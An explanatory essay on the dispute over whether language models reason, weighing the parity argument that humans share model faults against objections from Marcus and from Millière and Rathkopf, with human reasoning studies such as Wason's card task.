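# Human reasoning as a yardstick for language models, and the use of human words to describe them

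## The dispute and its basic terms

Researchers disagree over whether the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can reason, and much of the disagreement involves comparing them with people. When such a program fails a reasoning test, some conclude that it does not really reason. Others answer that people fail in the same ways, yet nobody concludes that people cannot reason. A related dispute is whether words first used for people, such as "thinking", "effort" and "giving up", describe anything in a machine.

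Both disputes intensified in the summer of 2025. In June, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, reported that several models solved small versions of four puzzles but failed completely at larger ones. Near the point of failure, the models also wrote less working before answering, although they had room for more. In August, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), from Arizona State University, summarized this finding by saying that models "may overthink easy problems and give up on harder ones". The paper concluded from this and similar results that models are "not principled reasoners but rather sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

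Zhao and colleagues also ran their own experiment, training small models from scratch on strings of letters and a few operations, such as shifting every letter thirteen places along the alphabet or moving the first letter to the end. For the string APPL and those two operations in turn, the training text gave the intermediate result NCCY and then the answer CCYN. The models did well on problems like those in training but badly on new combinations of operations, on longer or shorter strings, and on queries containing a stray symbol. The two phrases that caused the dispute come from the paper's survey of other people's work, not from this experiment.

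The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, quoted the phrases and replied that they are all true of human reasoners too. Some readers objected that engineers build machines to have skills, and that a human failing is no excuse for a faulty machine. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who also works at Arizona State but did not write the August paper, thought people were too quick to call the models' intermediate text "thinking". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of these systems, reports this complaint in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

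### Language models, reasoning models and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that engineers have trained to continue text. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A simple program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the answer is complete.

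A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass through its network. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that Transformers, the usual design for language models, cannot in one pass solve many problems that require a sequence of dependent steps. Generating intermediate text can get around this limit, because each extra token brings another pass that can draw on everything already written.

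This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began in 2022 as a prompting trick in which users got better answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems by showing a model worked examples or asking it to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write such text without being asked. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model.

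Suppose somebody asks a reasoning model how many packs of six pens a teacher must buy for a class of forty, one pen each. Before it answers "seven", the model might write:

> Six packs make 36 pens. That is 4 short. Wait, can she buy part of a pack? No, only whole packs. Seven packs make 42. So seven.

The thinking tokens are the thirty to forty tokens in that passage. On a hard problem, a model may produce tens of thousands. Papers often report the number of thinking tokens as "reasoning effort", as Shojaee and colleagues do. This number measures how much text the model produced before its answer, but not strain, which is a large part of what people mean by effort when they describe one another.

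A model's text can be called a "chain of thought" whether or not it records any thinking. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe chain of thought as a technique by which models "verbalise" a rationale of several steps, and they warn that the rationale can mislead. The word "verbalise" assumes a little too much, because it implies that the model already has something to put into words. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the text contradicts itself. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year or a normal year, Google's Gemini stated the rule for leap years, used it to show that 1776 was a leap year, and then concluded that the country was founded in a normal year.

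That passage is plainly a bad argument, but it may still be faithful. A chain of thought is faithful if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. A reader cannot determine this by checking the logic, because a model may write a sound argument that had little to do with its answer, or accurately describe a muddled process.

### Level, kind and process

Comparing models with people can answer at least three questions. One, the question of level, is how well the model does compared with people. Answering it requires a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. "Better than humans" means little unless we know which humans were tested, how long they had and whether they were allowed paper.

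Another question, about kind, is whether what the model does is reasoning at all. Here people serve as the agreed example of something that reasons, and their scores matter only as far as they bear on whether the model reasons too. The remaining question, about process, is whether the model reaches its answer the way people do.

Addition, an example that Millière and Rathkopf use for a related purpose, shows that how well a candidate scores, whether it can add, and whether it adds as people do are separate questions. Imagine three candidates taking a test made up of sums of two four-digit numbers. The first is a stored table of every such sum. It gets full marks, which puts it above almost any person, but it is not adding and could not answer any sum with five-digit numbers. The second is a neural network that has learned a general method of its own. It also gets full marks, and it can add,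 because its method works on new numbers, but the method looks nothing like working in columns and carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. The third is a nine-year-old who works in columns and gets a third of the sums wrong. She has the lowest score of the three, but she is adding, and she does it as people do.

The table and the network have the same score, so we can't tell from the score which of them adds. Knowing that something adds is also not enough to tell how it adds or how well, since both the network and the child add.

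Reasoning is harder to define than addition, but the same gaps appear in the actual dispute. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a well-known open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem. Kambhampati does not dispute the achievement. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine. But his working hypothesis is that such models do what he calls approximate retrieval, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the model reasons "like a human would", and he pointed to the published chain of thought. The two men agree that the level is high but disagree about kind and process. Bubeck's evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain, and even the original would show how the model reached its proof only if it were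 faithful.

The other side can easily get confused too. The fact that people also make a certain mistake is first a fact about level. Goedecke wants to use it to argue about kind, which requires a further premise about what the mistake can and cannot show. He also asks why anyone should be surprised that models "reason like humans do", given that they learn from human text, and this brings in process too.

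### Competence, performance and auxiliary factors

Test scores are the main evidence in this dispute, but they can mislead in both directions. A student may pass by cheating, or may know the subject well and fail out of nerves. Cognitive scientists describe such cases using the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence usually means a system's internal knowledge. To avoid assuming that machines know things, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

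An auxiliary factor is something other than the ability under test that lowers the score, such as the student's nerves. Models presumably don't get nervous, but Millière and Rathkopf identify other auxiliary factors that affect them. One of their examples comes from work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank on whether models are sensitive to grammar. A researcher can show the model two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and ask which is better, or check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The same model often does better when tested the second way. Answering a question about grammar is evidently an extra demand, and a model may fail to meet it even when it tracks the grammar well.

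A limit on thinking tokens can have the same effect. A model that fails a mathematics problem under a low limit may solve it under a higher one, even if nothing else changes. In other cases the obstacle is inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned modular addition, the addition used on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers who examined the networks found that one could already contain a general method for these sums and still score badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its score rose once further training had removed them.

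"Under ideal conditions" is vague enough that a determined defender could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor. The grammar example avoids this problem because the extra demand did lower the score, and the ability being tested can be described without mentioning that demand. People who disagree about which ability is being tested will also disagree about which factors are auxiliary. For example, a mistake at step four hundred may be irrelevant to a test of understanding a method, but it is a failure on a test of carrying out four hundred steps correctly.

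### Anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism

Millière and Rathkopf suspect that researchers apply the distinction mostly one way, readily saying that a good score does not prove competence in a model but hesitating to say that a bad score does not disprove it. They think the reason is a respectable wish to avoid anthropomorphism, which is attributing human qualities to something without sufficient evidence. But in avoiding it, researchers may fall into anthropocentrism, which is applying human standards to something, or denying it an ability because it differs from humans, without sufficient justification.

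Anthropomorphism is the mistake of attributing human traits to something that doesn't have them, and anthropocentrism is the mistake of measuring it by human standards that don't apply. The first usually makes a model look better than it is and the second usually makes it look worse, but they are separate errors, and a writer can make both within a few lines. For example, someone might write, "The model lost patience halfway through the long division. Anyone who could really divide would have finished. So it cannot divide." The first sentence is anthropomorphic because nobody measured any patience. The second is anthropocentric because it applies an expectation about people to a machine, with no reason to think that it carries over. Removing the word "patience" would not fix that inference.

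Both definitions require a lack of evidence or justification, so applying a human word or standard to a machine is not an error in itself. Anyone who calls it an error has to show that the support is missing. A person can also be strict about the standard and relaxed about the words, or the reverse. Goedecke's (2025) earlier reply to the Apple group, *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, defended the models' ability to reason and said they failed on the longest puzzles because they "don't want to" work through them. He and the researchers he criticises agree about vocabulary.

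Some writers judge models by human reasoning and rely on the parity argument, that if people who reason have a certain fault, the same fault in a model cannot show that the model isn't reasoning. Their opponents reject that comparison, and some look instead for a reasoner-independent criterion, a test, such as logical validity, that can be stated without mentioning humans or any other kind of reasoner. Writers also disagree about which human words to use for models. Kambhampati and others would stop describing the models' intermediate text as thinking, while defenders of ordinary speech would keep at least those mental words that name a disposition (a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions) without implying feeling.

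## The case for judging models by human reasoning

In his reply to Zhao and colleagues, Goedecke judges models by how people reason. How well his argument works depends partly on what their experiment found.

### The letter experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained their own models so that they would know exactly what was in each model's training data. There are 456,976 possible four-letter strings. The thirteen-place shift and the move of the first letter to the end can be applied in sequence in four ways: shift then shift, shift then move, move then shift, and move then move. The main model used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, reduced to four layers. Goedecke put its size at about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), but an expanded version of the paper lists that configuration at 68,000 and adds models of up to three billion.

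The most striking failures involve new combinations. One model practised three of the four sequences and was then told to shift twice in a row, the one it had not practised. It wrote the correct intermediate string every time but reached the correct final string in only 0.01 percent of cases. The researchers think it continued with the most similar sequence from its training. An answer from another model, which had practised only "shift then move", fits this explanation well. Told to shift HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first shift, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU. Two shifts of thirteen places return every letter to itself, so the correct answer was HUSP.

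The opposite pattern also appeared when models that had practised "shift then move" were given "move then shift". They got every final answer right and every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models reached the right answer by following the practised order instead of the requested one.

Changes in length were just as damaging. After training on four-letter strings, the model got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and in one case it answered a five-letter question with four letters. Models trained on two operations in a row failed on problems that required one or three. Meaningless symbols in the query also lowered the score, mostly when they disrupted the letters or the names of the operations. Models quickly learned a new combination after further training on the new kind of problem, using as little as 0.015 percent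 of the unseen data.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain of thought is "structured pattern matching" limited by the training data, and that the same holds for large commercial models. They support this with a theorem, which in the expanded version says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n).

Here loss is a measure of error, B is the largest loss a single answer can incur, Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, and n is the number of training examples. The proof assumes bounded losses and independent examples but uses no fact about chains of thought, so the same inequality would hold for a learner that reasons. The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not show that the loss must grow as the problems become less familiar. The case against reasoning therefore rests on the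 experiments rather than the theorem.

The expanded version repeats some of the experiments on two much larger models already trained on ordinary language, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 14 billion. After further training on the letter problems, both were perfect on familiar sequences. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama got 8.52 percent right and Qwen 0.01 percent. This makes it harder to blame the failures on size alone. But the researchers gave these models 24,000 rounds of training with 128 examples in each, about three million in all. That much training on a narrow set of patterns may teach a model to reproduce them regardless of what it could do before. The result is therefore better evidence about the effects of narrow training than about how a large model would handle the same puzzle explained in words.

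### Goedecke's reply

Goedecke had only the original version, and he thought its models were far too small to show anything about reasoning. The larger models partly address that objection, but not his complaint that the letter task isn't a reasoning task. He thinks reasoning involves choosing between options, and the chains of thought of real reasoning models are full of words such as "wait" and "actually" where the text changes direction. Applying two operations in a fixed order requires no such choice, so he calls it computation.

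His main complaint, however, is that the paper never compares its models with people. People also rely on templates, let irrelevant details affect their reasoning and give up on hard problems, and even very good reasoners struggle outside their own field. He calls the "principled reasoner" that the models fail to match "a Platonic ideal", which intelligent people would also fail to match.

Goedecke suggests two checks for papers on machine reasoning. A paper that claims the reasoning is fake should at least assess how well people reason, and ideally it should define real reasoning precisely. If a paper reports that models fail at a task, readers should ask whether the task requires considering several approaches or only following a set procedure. The Arizona State experiment does poorly on both checks because it had no human participants and its task is a set procedure.

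The check about human reasoning is sensible and reveals a real weakness in the paper. The check about tasks is easier to dispute. A student who tests an argument by filling in a truth table is following a set procedure, but many logicians would say she is reasoning. Goedecke also distinguishes reasoning from computation without mentioning people, which is a little awkward for a writer whose main point is that we should look at people.

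He also offers little evidence about people. To support the claim that experts go wrong outside their fields, he mentions an old observation that creationists include a disproportionate number of engineers. Psychologists have much better evidence, discussed below after the argument itself.

### The parity argument, step by step

Let F stand for some fault, such as relying on a familiar template where it doesn't apply. The parity argument then runs as follows.

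1. People can reason.
2. People show fault F.
3. If being free of F were necessary for reasoning, nothing that shows F could reason.
4. So being free of F is not necessary for reasoning.
5. So the fact that a model shows F does not prove that the model cannot reason.

The argument is valid, and almost nobody will deny that people can reason or that a necessary condition has to hold in every case. The open question for any particular fault is whether people show it. Goedecke had already used the same argument against the Apple paper. One of that paper's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. The shortest solution with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. Goedecke pointed out that many people could not write all of these out without a mistake, and nobody thinks those people are unable to reason.

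Nathan Lambert makes a related argument in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). He writes that individual failures cannot prove an ability is absent, and that anyone checking whether it exists should look at small, contained problems. He adds that people can fake reasoning too. As a student, he sometimes wrote out a more or less random method from memory to get partial credit.

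One reply is that people reason only some of the time. Perhaps a student who copies out a half-remembered method isn't reasoning at that moment, so her mistake doesn't show that someone can make such mistakes while reasoning. That may well be right, but if a person can fail to reason on one problem and reason on the next, a model's failure on one problem cannot show that it never reasons.

### How people do on simple tests of reasoning

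The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other." The task is to name the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a card with an A on one side and a number other than 4 on the other would break the rule. We have to turn over the A card, because its number might not be 4, and the 7 card, because its letter might be an A. The K card cannot break the rule because its letter is not an A, and the 4 card cannot break it because the rule allows any letter with a 4.

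Most people choose A and 4, or only A. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason pooled the results of several experiments, with 128 participants in total. Of these, 59 chose the equivalent of A and 4, 42 chose the equivalent of A alone, and 5 (about 4 percent) gave the right answer.

People do much better when the content is familiar. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine checking that anyone drinking beer was over nineteen. Each of four cards showed what a person was drinking or how old they were. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly picked the beer drinker and the person who was under age, although the problem has the same logical form as the one with letters and numbers. This is good evidence for Goedecke's claim about templates. It also suggests that the failure on the abstract version is partly one of performance, since most of these students could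 find the right cards in a familiar setting.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured it in 1983 with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of them ran: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in real life, but it doesn't follow. The premises would hold in a world where cigarettes were the only addictive things if some cigarettes were cheap and not addictive. The researchers told participants to judge only whether the conclusion followed, and across three experiments they accepted these shares of the arguments:

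| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

If participants had judged only by logic, the two figures in each row would be about equal. Logic had some effect, since participants accepted more of the valid arguments in each column. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

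The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things more probable together than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combination cannot be more probable. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B. In their 1983 paper, 85 percent of 142 students chose the combination.

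Some psychologists dispute whether logic and probability theory are the right norms for these tasks. If they are, people clearly have the faults of relying on familiar content, being distracted by irrelevant beliefs and making some elementary errors of logic. The numbers give less support to the claims that people overthink easy problems or give up on hard ones. Most readers will accept those claims from experience, and Lambert also draws on experience when he recalls classmates who walked out of a hard exam early.

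### How much the argument proves

The parity argument shows that a fault people share is not conclusive evidence against a model. The fault may still be some evidence, and the human numbers help to determine how much. By Bayes' rule, seeing a fault multiplies the odds that something reasons by

P(fault, if it reasons) / P(fault, if it does not reason).

Suppose we think a model is as likely to reason as not, and it then fails Wason's abstract task. People fail this task about 96 percent of the time. If reasoners in general fail it about as often, then even if things that don't reason always fail it, the odds that the model reasons fall only from 1 to 0.96. The probability falls from 50 to 49 percent, so the failure is very weak evidence that the model doesn't reason. But if the model made some other mistake, which only 2 percent of reasoners but everything else would make, the probability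 would fall from 50 to about 2 percent.

The parity argument is therefore strong for faults that are common in people and weak for faults that are rare. Goedecke's examples of human weakness answer the general remarks in the paper's survey of earlier work quite well, but they don't obviously answer its main experimental result, from the letter experiment. Nobody gave the task to people, but an adult who had learned to shift letters and to move them would presumably have little trouble shifting twice. If so, people don't typically share the models' failure, and Goedecke has to rely on his other objections, that the models were too small or too narrowly trained and that the task required no reasoning.

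The calculation also assumes that other reasoners would fail about as often as people. Anyone who thinks machines might reason very differently has little reason to assume this, and without that assumption we can't use the human numbers to decide how much a machine's mistake should count.

The argument rebuts one reason for thinking that models don't reason, but it gives no positive reason to think that they do. It applies equally well to things that plainly don't reason. A program of a few lines could pick every card in Wason's task whose symbol appears in the rule. Given the rule about A and 4, it would pick A and 4, the most common human answer. Because people make the same mistake, the mistake doesn't prove that the program can't reason, but we can tell from its code that it isn't reasoning.

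The same example shows why people and models may make the same error for different reasons. People who choose A and 4 may also be drawn to the symbols that the rule mentions, or they may read the rule as working in both directions, so that a 4 requires an A as well. We can't tell which from the answer alone. Lambert responds to the criticism that models only match patterns by saying that people only match patterns too, which goes further than the evidence. He concedes that the two do it "in different ways", but if so, calling both pattern matching doesn't tell us much about either.

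### Other reasons for using people as the standard

Someone who rejects the parity argument could still think human reasoning is the right place to start, because people are the only undisputed example of something that reasons in language. Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other, and it is easy to recognise because people do it. We can use human reasoning to test a definition of reasoning even if it doesn't supply one, because a definition that excluded everything people do would be wrong, just as a definition of "bird" that excluded sparrows would be.

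In Interconnects, Lambert adopts AI researcher Ross Taylor's definition of reasoning as the process of drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations. He thinks a useful definition should cover both what people do and what future machines will do. He compares human reasoning to the flapping of a bird's wing. Birds inspired people to build flying machines, but the machines that worked did not flap. The analogy supports taking people as proof that reasoning is possible, and it counts against requiring machines to copy them. It is less helpful in deciding whether a given machine reasons, because that is harder to see than whether an aeroplane is off the ground. Lambert says the comparison is harder to make for reasoning because flight is physical, while our view of reasoning is tied to our own experience of it.

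The training of language models is another reason to compare them with people. They learn from human text that includes arguments, worked solutions and mistakes, so Goedecke expects them to reason as people do. Kambhampati starts from the same fact and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model has absorbed so many examples of written reasoning that it can stitch together a plausible solution without learning a general method. Under either account, models are likely to produce text, including chains of thought, that looks human, but it is much less clear whether the process behind it is similar to human reasoning.

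People who build models also invite the comparison with human reasoning. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on outside help, such as the proof-checking program Lean, Bubeck answered that the model reasons like a human would. "And when humans reason, we don't use Lean," he added. The comparison was his reason for saying that the model needed no checker. His claim is about people as well as the model, so the natural way to test it is to find out how people reason and look for the same thing in the model. It would be unfair to hold every developer to a standard that Bubeck chose, but a company that describes its model's successes as human-like reasoning can hardly object when critics ask whether the failures are human-like too.

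### Turing's human standard

The idea of judging machines against people is much older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" He considered answering by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", but rejected this because it would turn the question into an opinion poll. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

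The game uses a human standard, but Turing limited what it tested. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he explained that written questions and answers could cover almost any field of human activity while leaving out abilities that did not matter. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Marking a language model down because it can't hold a pencil would be the same mistake.

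Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and lose the game because of that difference. Turing called this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. If a machine plays badly, the objection still stands, and we cannot tell from the result whether the machine cannot think or thinks in a way that the game does not reward.

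## Two objections to the human yardstick

Critics object to comparing language models with people for opposite reasons. Gary Marcus thinks the comparison is too lenient, because people built computers to do what people do badly. Millière and Rathkopf think it can be too harsh, because a model may have an ability that shows up poorly on tests made for people. One could accept both objections, since Marcus is mostly concerned with what we should demand of machines, and Millière and Rathkopf with what we can infer from a machine's score.

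### Marcus's demand for reliability

In his essay for Communications of the ACM, Marcus concedes that many ordinary people would fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. The parity argument depends on this fact, and he calls it a weakness in the Apple group's argument. He doesn't think it helps the models much, because people invented computers and calculators to solve long, tedious problems without mistakes. He is mainly interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He thinks such a system should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and he does not want one that fails to carry the one "just because sometimes humans do".

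The Tower of Hanoi suits this argument because its method is short. To move eight disks, you move the top seven to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then put the seven on top of it. The same rule applies to the seven, then the six, and so on. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1, which gives 127 moves for seven disks and 255 for eight. Marcus points out that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved the puzzle by computer in 1957, and that students now do so in their first semester. In the Apple group's tests, Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disk version less than 80 percent of the time and almost never solved the eight-disk version.

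Those results date from mid-2025 and are poor evidence about later models. Even then, two readers replied under the essay that a model had solved the puzzle, one with eight disks and the other with nine, although the second said it worked only at off-peak hours. Marcus would hardly take this as a refutation. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, his answer to attempts to rebut the paper, he accepts that bigger models may do better but complains that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. A model that succeeds with six disks seems to have mastered the puzzle but then fails with eight, so users have to test everything constantly.

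Marcus also argues that people have an excuse models lack, because people often fail for lack of memory and a model has gigabytes of it. This is less convincing than it sounds, because most of those gigabytes hold the network's adjustable numbers, which stay fixed while the model answers. To keep track of where the disks are, the model has to rely on the text so far. Marcus's point still has some force, since that text contains every move the model has written, and a person with the same record could blame far fewer of her mistakes on memory.

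Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, gave Marcus a different argument. His group had also given the models the solution algorithm, so that they only had to follow the steps, and the models did no better. He said the group had judged from the text the models wrote along the way that their "process is not logical and intelligent", and he denied that this argument assumed people have no limits.

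### Charges of a double standard

Marcus accuses the models' defenders of a "bait and switch". He says they promise an AGI that will revolutionise the world, then ask for some credit when a system fails at a puzzle because people make errors too. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, makes the opposite accusation. He writes that critics complain when a model gives different answers to the same question, but a hundred security experts would also disagree widely about how to do a security assessment. If one expert assessed the same target ten times over a few months, he argues, those assessments would vary widely too.

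There is some evidence that people do judge machines more harshly. Psychologists use the term "perfection scheme" for the expectation that machines, unlike people, will perform consistently and without fault. *Human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (2026), on om.co, reports that a 2022 study in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication found that people reacted more strongly, and judged the failure more punitively, when an AI breached this expectation. This helps explain the attitude Miessler dislikes, but it doesn't show whether the attitude is wrong. The attitude may be reasonable if Marcus is right about why we build computers.

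It is also consistent to say that a system is better than people at some tasks and no better at others, just as a chess champion may drive badly. The problem arises when someone counts every problem a model solves as evidence that it reasons, but dismisses its failures on similar problems because people fail too. A critic who attributes every success to memorised text and every failure to an inability to reason makes the same mistake in reverse.

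Some critics also object that anyone who says "humans do it too" is claiming to know more about human thinking than anybody knows. This objection is weak against the parity argument, which requires only that people who can reason make a certain mistake. Wason's card task shows that they do, without any theory of what goes on in the brain. The objection is much stronger against people who say that a chain of thought is just how human thinking works, or that people are only pattern matchers themselves, because we can't know whether two processes are alike without knowing something about both.

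### Whether unreliability shows a lack of reasoning

A calculator multiplies without error, but nobody thinks it reasons. As Goedecke pointed out, people who can reason also make mistakes in long puzzles. So reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning. Marcus's comparison with calculators gives a good reason to want reliable machines, but it doesn't settle whether unreliable ones reason.

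The pattern of mistakes can be as important for trust as their number. According to United Nations University's *Strange errors and familiar flaws*, human errors cluster in predictable places, such as the edge of what a person knows or the end of a long shift, and people usually realise when they are out of their depth. Hospitals mark the site of an operation and accountants use double-entry bookkeeping because they know roughly how their colleagues go wrong. The errors of language models, according to the paper, don't follow this pattern. If that is right, an employer could reasonably trust a person over a model with the same error rate, without taking a view on which of them reasons.

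How much reliability we need also depends on the job. In a blog post linking to Marcus's reply, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he cares only whether language models have useful applications today, and that they are useful to him whether or not they can solve the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus answered that he can still criticise claims that AGI is imminent even if the models are somewhat useful. The two views are compatible, and neither addresses whether the models reason.

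Marcus does address that question when he discusses computer code. Some models can solve the puzzle by writing a short program, which ought to count as a success if all we want is the right moves. Marcus welcomes this as support for his view that AI should combine neural networks with symbolic programs, but says models cannot yet do it reliably or in general. He adds that solving the puzzle with a program misses the purpose of the test. A student who has to integrate by hand might complain that software could do it instantly, but her teacher wants to know whether she understands integration.

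His point about exams is fair, but it fits badly with the rest of his case. A teacher who wanted to test understanding would not set a problem with 255 steps and give no marks for getting 254 of them right. Very long puzzles can show whether a machine could replace a calculator, but they are a rather poor test of whether it understands a method. Mirzadeh's argument is more relevant because it concerns how the models went about the task.

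Marcus also asks why anyone would trust a model with military strategy or molecular biology if it can't solve a puzzle as basic as the Tower of Hanoi. The question would make sense for a person, since someone who can't follow simple instructions is unlikely to do well at molecular biology. But the order of difficulty may be different for a machine. A calculator can multiply nine-digit numbers but can't read a shopping list. Marcus rejects the human standard when it would excuse a model's failures, but here he relies on a human sense of what is basic.

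### Auxiliary oversight

In the 2026 Computational Linguistics version of their article, Millière and Rathkopf warn against assumptions of this kind and describe two forms of anthropocentric bias. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking the possibility that a model has the ability being tested but failed because of some other factor. They think this happens when researchers either give models less support than they give people on the same task or design a task with a component that is trivial for people but hard for a model.

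They divide auxiliary factors into three kinds. One is the auxiliary task demand, an extra task that the test adds to the one being studied, such as answering a question about grammar.

A computational bottleneck is a limit on the resources available for the task itself, like making a student do a sum in her head when she could do it on paper. The usual remedy is to let the model write a longer chain of thought, but this also changes what it has to put into words. To test the effect of extra computation separately, Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model, built by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat its internal computation before producing any text. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow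 sticks". After more repetitions, it favored "glow sticks", the correct answer. The model's parameters did not change and it wrote no intermediate words, so the extra computation alone accounts for the improvement.

Millière and Rathkopf's third kind is interference between mechanisms, as when memorised answers got in the way of a general method in the networks that learned modular addition. A fully trained network can also contain several methods for the same problem, and a cruder one may spoil the output of a better one. They compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from her other language intrude. They consider the objection that this is too charitable and that such a model's competence is just fragile. They reply that researchers can isolate the general mechanism inside the network and find that it works, even when something else suppresses its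 output.

### Hu and Frank's experiments

The best evidence for auxiliary task demands comes from Hu and Frank's *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They tested 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of which had been trained further after learning to continue text. Each item in the grammar experiment was a pair of sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

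The direct test compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences. A sentence made of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ has the probability

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

and the model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher one. The other test asks which sentence is more grammatically correct and compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Hu and Frank asked each question twice with the sentences in opposite orders, so that a model that always favoured "1" would score 50 percent. Models generally did better on the direct test, and two of the five families of models scored hardly better than chance on the question.

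A sceptic could reply that one test is simply easier than the other. Hu and Frank therefore made a further prediction, which they took from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the names, and extra demands tend to hurt younger children most. If something similar holds for language models, the gap between the two tests should be larger for less capable models. They measured the gap as a difference in log odds:

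gap = log(d / (1 − d)) − log(q / (1 − q)),

where d is the share correct on the direct test and q is the share correct on the question. A model that scores 80 percent on the direct test and 50 percent on the question has a gap of about 1.4, while one that scores 90 and 80 percent has a gap of about 0.8.

The gap shrank as models grew, although the result for grammar was only just significant (p = 0.046). The evidence was stronger for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and for completing patterns of digits (p = 0.009). Hu and Frank also followed one model through ten stages of its training and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. They used only one wording for each question, but Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared direct probabilities with three kinds of prompt in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language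 models*, and found a similar pattern in English and Chinese.

The prediction did not clearly hold in a fourth set of problems, which had a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, somebody pays $13 in total for a coat and a chair, the chair is $10 dearer, and the task is to find the price of the coat. Many people want to answer $3, but the coat costs $1.50. In the less demanding version of the test, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Large models strongly favoured the tempting answer. Small models slightly favoured the correct one, but they gave much more probability to odd answers that were neither. A small model could therefore pass an item without being able to solve the problem.

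This result suggests that removing demands does not always give a truer picture. Hu and Frank say that a less demanding test should measure the intended ability better, but need not be easier. In arithmetic, for example, larger numbers make a test harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand. The comparison of $1.50 with $3 removed the demand of producing an answer, but it also removed much of the reasoning that the problem tested.

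### Mechanistic chauvinism

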